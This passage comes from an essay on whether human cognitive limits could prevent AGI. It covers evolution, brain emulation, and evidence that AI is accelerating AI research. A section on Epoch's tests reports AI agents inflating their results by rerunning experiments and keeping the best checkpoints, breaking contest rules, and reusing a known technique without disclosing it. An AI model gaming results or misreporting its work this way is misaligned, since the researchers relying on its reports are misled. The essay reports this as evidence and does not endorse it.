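Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims humans will never solve a problem should show that no possible combination of aids, including aids not yet invented, would bring people any closer to solving it. Checking the combinations one by one is impractical, since even 20 aids can be combined in more than a million ways (2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575).

A general proof can meet this demand, which may otherwise look unfair. Turing's proof about the halting problem, for instance, covers every possible program without anyone having to check them one by one. Defenders of closure have no comparable proof about the laws of intelligence.

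However, nobody has shown that every combination of aids will fail to help humans find these laws, and nobody has shown that at least one will succeed. The lack of proof for one view is not evidence for the other. Boudry and colleagues largely accept this in their conclusion, saying that nobody can completely rule out an abrupt end to human inquiry and calling pessimism "premature" rather than false. That is enough to answer someone who says AGI is unattainable, but not to support a forecast that people will build it.

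### Rees and Horgan

The astronomer Martin Rees, whom the science journalist John Horgan quotes in Scientific American, thinks that science "will hit the buffers at some point". Rees suggests that some concepts may be as far beyond us as Darwinism is beyond a monkey, and that very complex systems, such as our own brains, may be the first things we fail to understand. If he is right about brains, the limit would be very close to the one premise 2 needs.

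Deutsch replied in his interview with Patel that any special hardware such concepts required would be a kind of computer, so people could build an artificial version and connect it to their brains. But people who lack a concept may also not know which device would supply it, so they would still face the problem of finding the right program. Rees, however, describes a possibility and gives no evidence that the science of intelligence is an example of it.

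Deutsch wants science to solve the deepest mysteries and never run out of them. These wishes are compatible, although Horgan accuses him of a contradiction. Someone who counts upwards forever will reach any whole number you name and never run out of numbers. Likewise, scientists could eventually solve every problem while each solution raised new ones, which is what Deutsch expects.

Deutsch also told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". This claim is more open to criticism because it is hard to test. Deutsch could dismiss any permanent mystery as not worth understanding, though he could hardly say that about general intelligence, which he has wanted to understand for decades.

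Horgan's best objection is to arguments from past success. In *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?* (1996), he argues that the rapid progress of modern science is a fluke, produced by an unusual combination of economic, political and intellectual conditions, so people cannot assume it will continue. This objection applies to Boudry and colleagues, who cite the "remarkable history of scientific successes" to support their optimism. But Horgan explicitly limits his forecast to pure science, the attempt to understand the universe and our place in it, and excludes applied science. For example, he thinks scientists will never learn why there is something rather than nothing. Building AGI does not depend on answering that, and he has predicted that superintelligent machines, if people create them, will be just as baffled by their own existence.

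Deutsch agrees with Horgan that progress could stop. He told Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee progress, and that decline could begin tomorrow. He also told Sana that every creative society before the Enlightenment had destroyed itself by impeding its own ability to solve problems. When Patel asked about the slowdown in research over the past 50 years, Deutsch blamed academic culture, which he thinks people can repair. He believes physicists would have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s if a similar stagnation in theoretical physics had not begun in the 1920s. He offered no measurements to support this, but if he is right, bad institutions can delay a science by several decades even when the human mind does not limit it.

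## The case that intelligence can be built without its laws

Deutsch expects people to find the laws of intelligence eventually, but many AI researchers reject premise 1 and think they can build AGI without those laws. If they are right, human limits could prevent AGI only if even the methods that require very little understanding were beyond people. People might evolve an intelligent program the way animals evolved, train one on examples, copy a brain, or improve crude machines by trial and error.

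### Evolution as a precedent

Human intelligence arose through natural selection, a process that involves no understanding. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that engineers should therefore be able to produce intelligence too. He compared it to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people achieved it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process and that, if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

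Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. One, the argument from problem difficulty, holds that evolution's success shows intelligence is not extremely hard to find, so clever engineers will probably find it. This assumes that engineers are good at finding designs. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumption needs separate evidence, and anyone who accepts premise 2 will reject it.

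The argument from evolutionary algorithms is a stronger objection to premise 2. People could run something like evolution on a computer by testing many varied programs, copying the best ones with random changes, and repeating. This takes hardly any insight but a great deal of computing power, and it works only if evolution's success on Earth was not an extraordinary fluke.

### How lucky was evolution?

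Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, every civilisation that evolved would look back and see that evolution had produced it. We may therefore be unable to infer how likely intelligence was to evolve from the fact that humans evolved alone. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

They try to correct for it with two rival rules, which they illustrate with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman who knows all this discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms.

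Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only one person in a hundred is. The probability of heads is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 1/100) = 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her own existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads before she learns her room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

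The two rules disagree just as sharply about evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, far more observers exist, so the Self-Indication Assumption makes easy evolution vastly more probable. Shulman and Bostrom consider several complications, such as the absence of visible aliens, and still find that under this rule there is almost no chance that intelligence was extremely hard to evolve. But this result uses almost no biological evidence. The rule also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that it is real. Basing a forecast about AGI on this rule would be unwise.

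Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, judging how hard intelligence was to evolve requires evidence that the selection effect does not distort. One source is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory, complex learning and tool use, as did crows and elephants. The selection effect does not require observers to find clever animals outside their own ancestry, so these abilities were probably not very hard to evolve once nervous systems existed. However, the evolution of nervous systems may have been an unlikely event in the shared ancestry of all these animals, and no other living species has reached the human level.

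The timing of human evolution also suggests that intelligence did not require dozens of improbable steps. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in sequence within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, and humans appeared about 80% of the way through, with about 1.1 billion years left. If there were seven hard steps, 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the planets that produce intelligence would produce it this early. If there were a hundred, the figure would be about one in five billion. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

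But this reasoning limits only the number of hard steps, and any one of them could still have been astronomically improbable. Their importance for AGI depends on where in evolution they came. Engineers already have computers, so they can ignore a hard step at the origin of life or of complex cells, but they may have to repeat one in the basic design of the neuron. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the evidence gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support.

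### What it would cost to run evolution again

Even if intelligence didn't evolve by a fluke, the computing power needed to simulate its evolution is a problem. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they add a factor of ten for all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To simulate a billion years of 10²⁵ such neurons in one year, a computer would need 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Allowing for simpler and more detailed models, they give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

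The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the fastest today are a little over a hundred times faster. At the assumed rate of improvement, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century of progress would barely reach the bottom of the range.

Engineers could avoid much of this computation, because natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Much of it acts on other traits, such as immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Engineers could test programs on reasoning alone, in simple artificial worlds. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows, but they doubt this would be enough. The savings also depend on people knowing what to test for and which parts of evolution to leave out, so this method still requires some human insight.

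### Teaching a machine nobody understands

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing guessed that a program able to hold a humanlike conversation would need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need about fifty years to write it (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion), provided they threw nothing away. As a faster method, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

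Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would correct it. He also wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

Today's AI developers do something similar with gradient descent. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, or weights. The smallest example has one weight, *w*, which multiplies the input. Suppose the training data contain an input of 2 with a correct output of 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error, meaning how fast the error changes as *w* changes, is 4(2*w* − 6), which is −16 here. A negative slope means raising *w* will reduce the error, so the program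 raises *w* by a tenth of the slope's size, to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the error 0.64. One more step brings *w* to 2.92 and the error to about 0.03.

A large network has billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each one would affect the network's error, all at once. This is much more efficient than evolution, which works through random changes and selection. Engineers still choose the data, the measure of error and the arrangement of the network, but they don't choose the weights, which determine what the network can do.

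In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from the history of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to build in their own knowledge because that produces better results within the span of a project. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and before long a general method that uses far more of it does better. In chess, for example, brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs built around human knowledge, as Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* recounts. Sutton thinks that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity.

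If he is right, builders of AGI do not need a theory of what an intelligent system knows or how it reasons, but they do need general methods. People had to invent backpropagation and the other techniques that made training practical. Premise 2 could still be true of some general method that nobody has thought of, though that would be a much smaller gap than lacking a full theory of the mind.

### How long is the recipe?

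The human genome gives a rough idea of how much information a recipe for intelligence has to contain. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to store because it is one of four letters. The total is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, and Kurzweil's estimate of its compressed size was far smaller. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the brain between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Storing one bit for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome.

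The genome therefore cannot list the brain's connections. It has to encode rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience, and much of the remaining information comes from the world.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes the same contrast in artificial networks. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code that students understand well. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

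They suspect that the weights have no short description because the world that shaped them has no short description either. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but centuries of instructional books have not reduced Go to a manageable number of rules. General knowledge is even harder to reduce. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song is about red ones, and nobody could derive these facts from a principle. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and past events soon stop affecting them. A brain cell, by contrast, may be unlike any other and may still be affected by events as far back as the animal's birth.

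Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns before trying to explain how it works. They also accept that humans may never understand a network trained on a complex task, though some superhuman successor might. In that case, the pessimists would be right that humans can't fully explain a mind, but people could still build one, because the rules for learning would be short enough to write down.

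The genome's size is evidence against the idea that the recipe for intelligence is too big for human minds to hold, but it is little help in estimating how long people would have to search for that recipe.

### Copying a brain

People could avoid searching for the laws of intelligence by copying a brain that already works. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's internal processes as well as its outward behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

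To make an emulation, researchers would record neurons in a living brain, then preserve the brain and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They would image every slice, usually with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. A computer would then run models of all the neurons, linked by the mapped connections. Researchers would compare the simulated activity with their recordings and connect the emulation to a simulated or robotic body.

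The table shows the progress so far. Most of the figures are from Zanichelli and colleagues. The fly map is newer, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map yet by number of neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped to the synapse | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half |
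| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex | Thousands at best |

At a resolution of 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ points, which take 2 petabytes to store at two bytes each. A whole human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take 2.4 million petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging it would take about 30,000 electron microscopes ten years. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the reconstruction of each neuron. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

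These limits aren't fixed, and some are already easing. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, but better software could greatly reduce that. Computing power is less of an obstacle. A Chinese group has already simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time, although it had to estimate the connections from brain scans.

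The harder problem is that nobody knows which details a copy has to include. Candidates include hormones, neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave), glia (brain cells that aren't neurons), and the rules by which synapses change. Leaving out something essential would spoil the copy, but including every molecule would take more resources than anyone could supply. In small animals, researchers can record the activity of many neurons to see what a model is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible, so researchers will have to infer how human neurons behave from their structure.

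Copying therefore does require some theory, as a defender of premise 1 can fairly point out, but only a theory of the parts. Researchers need to know what a neuron does with its inputs, which they can study one cell type at a time in a fly or a mouse. They do not need to know why 86 billion neurons together can do physics.

### Flies and worms in 2026

Research on flies gives some reason to think that wiring alone explains much of what a brain does. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled a fly brain of more than 127,000 neurons by treating every neuron as identical and adjusting a single number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model's predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments in 91% of 164 cases.

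Shiu now leads engineering at the San Francisco company Eon Systems, which put this model into a virtual body in March 2026. The virtual fly walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. However, the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists serious limitations. The team chose by hand how the activity of a few neurons would steer the body, and the legs are moved by separate controllers trained to imitate real flies. The fly's vision hardly affects its behavior, and the model largely lacks learning.

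Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues responded with *The digital sphinx*, in which a simulated roundworm brain controls a fly's body. They left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained additional networks to translate between it and the fly's senses and legs until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain a plan for six-legged walking. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggests that researchers also check whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour.

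After the full fly map was released in September, several people made new demonstrations, including one in which a fly plays the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a complete loop from the senses through the brain to movement. He writes that "we have not uploaded flies" and points out that a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties.

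Brunton's team got a body to walk using the wrong brain and some training, so lifelike movement doesn't prove that a copy is faithful. This matters less to someone who only wants a machine that works. If training can make up for that much missing biology, engineers who want AGI may never need an accurate copy.

Human brain emulation is likely a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Januszewski and Jain say only that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". Neither gives a reason to think it will stay out of reach.

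### A chip that neuroscience could not explain

A copy can work perfectly and still explain very little. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The map was good enough to simulate the chip exactly and run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. Jonas and Kording then studied the simulation as neuroscientists study brains.

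They first disabled each transistor in turn, much as researchers study the effects of brain damage. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and losing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The remaining 385 affected only some of the games. Transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which a particular game may or may not need at that moment, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

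Other methods were just as misleading. Some transistors switched more often at particular levels of screen brightness, though their function wasn't directly related to brightness. The average activity of regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for which parts influence which others got some connections right but missed an obvious one. A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors at once did detect the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But even together, these results didn't explain how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is what an electrical engineering student learns.

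Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want, about 1.5 gigabytes per second, and could do any experiment they liked. The enthusiasts had reproduced the chip from its wiring and the behaviour of a transistor, without having to rediscover its design. The equivalent for a brain would be a working emulation that left neuroscientists understanding the brain no better than before.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the limits of human minds. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years and understood it completely, so the failure lies in the methods. Jonas and Kording also tested the chip only while it started the games, and suggest that simpler tasks, such as repeating one sum, might have revealed more.

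### Engines before thermodynamics

Engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, but he wrongly assumed that heat is an indestructible fluid. Physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

The engines improved greatly during that century. In the 1760s James Watt found by experiment that a Newcomen engine wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder, and he added a separate chamber where the steam could condense. From 1811 mine engineers in Cornwall published monthly reports of how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. By copying the best engines, they roughly tripled the average in about thirty years, with little help from theory.

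Newcomen did have some science to work from, however. Scientists had shown in the previous century that air has weight and can push a piston into a vacuum, and his engine depended on this, though he had no general laws of heat. Builders of AGI might similarly need a number of specific facts about what works, which is much less than the general theory in premise 1.

The theory eventually mattered. Carnot had realised that an engine's efficiency depends on the temperatures it works between. In modern terms, no engine can turn more than 1 − *T*<sub>c</sub>/*T*<sub>h</sub> of its heat into work, where *T*<sub>h</sub> and *T*<sub>c</sub> are the hot and cold temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel used this theory to design a much hotter engine, which reached about 26% efficiency.

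### When trial and error stalls

A defender of premise 1 could accept the steam engine example but reply that trial and error sometimes fails. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Heating and mixing could never have worked, because chemical reactions do not change an atom's nucleus, which determines what element it is. Physicists made a tiny amount of gold from bismuth in 1980, but only because they had a theory of the nucleus and a particle accelerator.

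One difference between steam power and alchemy is feedback. Newcomen's engine wasted nearly all its heat, but it pumped water, so people had a reason to build more and could tell when one was better. An alchemist had no way of getting slightly closer to gold. AI development looks much more like steam in this respect. Gradient descent depends on measuring small improvements, and weak systems are useful enough to fund the development of stronger ones.

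Steady improvement can still lead to a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom describe how evolution could reach one if the first nervous system spread to every habitat but was a poor basis for intelligence. They note that engineers could get stuck in the same way, although people are better than evolution at switching approaches. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks where Sutton's lesson stops applying, and what researchers should do about other problems once present methods bring diminishing returns. Researchers who have a method but no theory of why it works may not know what to change when it stops working.

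Researchers sometimes discover by luck what no theory had led them to try. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had seemed to be only memorising its examples, but with the extra training it suddenly began to get new ones right. Researchers now call this "grokking".

If trial and error stalled, people could go back to looking for a theory, with better material to study than anyone has had before. Carnot had a century of working engines to think about. Researchers could take apart a stalled but impressive AI system, retrain it and measure everything inside it. AGI would be unattainable only if they still couldn't find the missing theory and the slow, expensive work of copying a brain also failed.

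## The case that machines can finish the science

If AGI depends on a general method that nobody has thought of, people may not have to discover it themselves. Premise 3 of the argument from human limits is that nothing else will discover what people can't. Those who reject this premise think AI systems well short of AGI could make the missing discoveries.

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known precursor of this idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" produce an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Thorstad, 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*). He thought it more likely than not that people would build the first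 such machine in the twentieth century.

### Does it take AGI to build AGI?

If premise 2 is true, people can't build Good's machine. Relying on it to finish the science is then circular, because AGI would have to exist before anyone could build it.

The solution is to proceed in stages, through a series of systems, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, that ends with an AGI. People must be able to build *A*₁ alone, and then to build each later system with the help of the one before it. No system has to build its successor unaided, and none before the last has to be generally intelligent. Engineers made precise machine tools in much this way. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut more accurate screws than a person could cut by hand, and machinists used accurate screws to build more accurate lathes.

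The series fails if even one step is impossible. If *A*₇ requires an idea that neither people nor *A*₆ can find, the first six successes don't help. The improvements must also be large enough in total. If the series starts at 1 on some scale of ability, the first improvement adds 1, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, no system in the series will get past 3.

Machines would not need to think better than people in general to finish the science, as long as they lacked the particular limits that hold people up. Current systems already lack some of those limits. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 60 trillion characters. A researcher reading ten characters a second would need about 20,000 careers to read that much. A trained network can also be copied in minutes, while every new specialist has to start learning from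 the beginning. These advantages are directly relevant to the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that researchers must learn before they can add to a field.

Machines are less obviously useful against the kind of hard limit McGinn describes. A model trained on human writing may have learned human concepts and their blind spots. But developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which rewards any method that reaches the answer, including ones no person would use. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so learning from human writing has not confined them to what people had already worked out.

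### How much AI already speeds up the research

Anthropic now has its Claude models write much of its code, while engineers direct and review the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), a typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

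METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied whether AI was speeding up the improvement of Anthropic's models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

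The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80%.

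If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so the growth rates of the two add together. Suppose that better methods used to supply 60% of progress and computing power 40%. For total progress to double while computing power grows as before, the contribution from methods must rise from 60% to 160% of the old total, so methods must improve about 2.7 times as fast.

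Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour *L* and experiments *C* matter equally, the rate at which researchers find better methods is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). Raising that rate 2.7-fold with the same *C* then takes about seven times as much labour, because 2.7² ≈ 7. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

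This agreement is weaker support than it seems. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by 19%. The calculation also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for 70%, a fourfold increase would be enough.

Cotra compares the effect to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and she doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. Her doubt fits Brooks's point that each new member of a large team adds to the time everyone spends talking. An assistant that makes one person faster avoids most of that extra communication.

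### A sudden fall in prediction error

OpenAI's figures also show an acceleration, by a different measure. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of a text, and call its average error the loss. The loss for a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30.

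OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on this measure is the key to understanding progress in AI. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values he published: GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

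Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe how quickly the loss fell across 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code, which was held out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the last, so one would have expected a slowdown.

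The loss figures alone don't show what caused the change. Larger training runs, better data and ideas from human researchers could all have contributed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR as saying that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Better research would produce that kind of gain, whether people or machines did it. The faster trend also covers less than a year at one company, and loss on a sample of code is a narrow test.

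Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a rush of fundamental advances in this kind of training as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. He has a stake in this forecast. If it came true, machines would be discovering general methods for building AI, contrary to premise 3.

### Research with no score to improve

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, do best when a computer can score every attempt. The company Prime Intellect asked agents to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible, with no human input. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list this among several tests in which agents beat human experts.

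The winning changes were mostly refinements, such as a better schedule for how much to adjust the weights at each step. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts contributions like these with deeper ones that people made to a similar contest. In October 2024, for example, a new method of adjusting the weights, called Muon, cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could find something closer to Muon. The group chose a technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the technique, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet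 access.

Sol's method produced 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for this and excluded gains that came from breaking the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reported inflated results, because they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Keeping the best run raises the reported score even when the method is useless. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty runs will be almost two points above the average.

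The human paper was probably in the training data of newer models, but they still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the technique without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. So coming up with ideas is only part of the difficulty, since carrying out even a known idea takes skill.

Kirgis and colleagues set a broader task. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional credit for graphics chips. The original authors graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

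The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but neither did. But the agents failed on judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

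These are small tests with demanding standards. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and their graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Epoch compared each model's attempt with a human method that became known because it worked. Most human teams that set out to invent a better training method also fail, and nobody publishes results comparing AI models with those teams.

Later results point the same way. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research problems, with 12 hours for each attempt. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of these leading models, nor any of four others, met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work. The tests may not stay informative for long. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities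 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues left people out of the research almost entirely, so they are evidence against full automation. The staged route to AGI requires only that people and machines together can take the next step. Experienced researchers have what the agents lacked, such as a sense of when to start again. On that view, the agents' failures are compatible with the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

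But a defender of premise 2 can reasonably reply that if the missing piece is an idea people cannot have, a partnership in which people supply the ideas and machines do the engineering will never find it. Engineering help is valuable against a soft limit because it makes experiments cheaper, so researchers can try more of them. To overcome a hard limit, the machines would have to come up with the idea themselves. Their results in mathematics suggest they can do this when a computer can check the answer, but there is still little evidence that they can do it in open-ended AI research.

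### Waiting for tests

Even a machine with excellent ideas has to find out which of them are true. If AI makes ideas easy to produce but tests stay slow, untested ideas will pile up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science.

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a project can go. The computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed a similar rule for computers. If testing takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46 of the original time, so it is only 2.2 times as fast. Even if everything except testing became instantaneous, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast.

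In most sciences, testing an idea means growing cells, recruiting patients or building apparatus. In AI research it usually means training a model, so the wait for results depends largely on computing power. Developers can shorten the wait by buying more, and can try an idea on a small model before paying to train a large one. AI research is therefore probably among the sciences that slow experiments limit least.

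### Thorstad's objection

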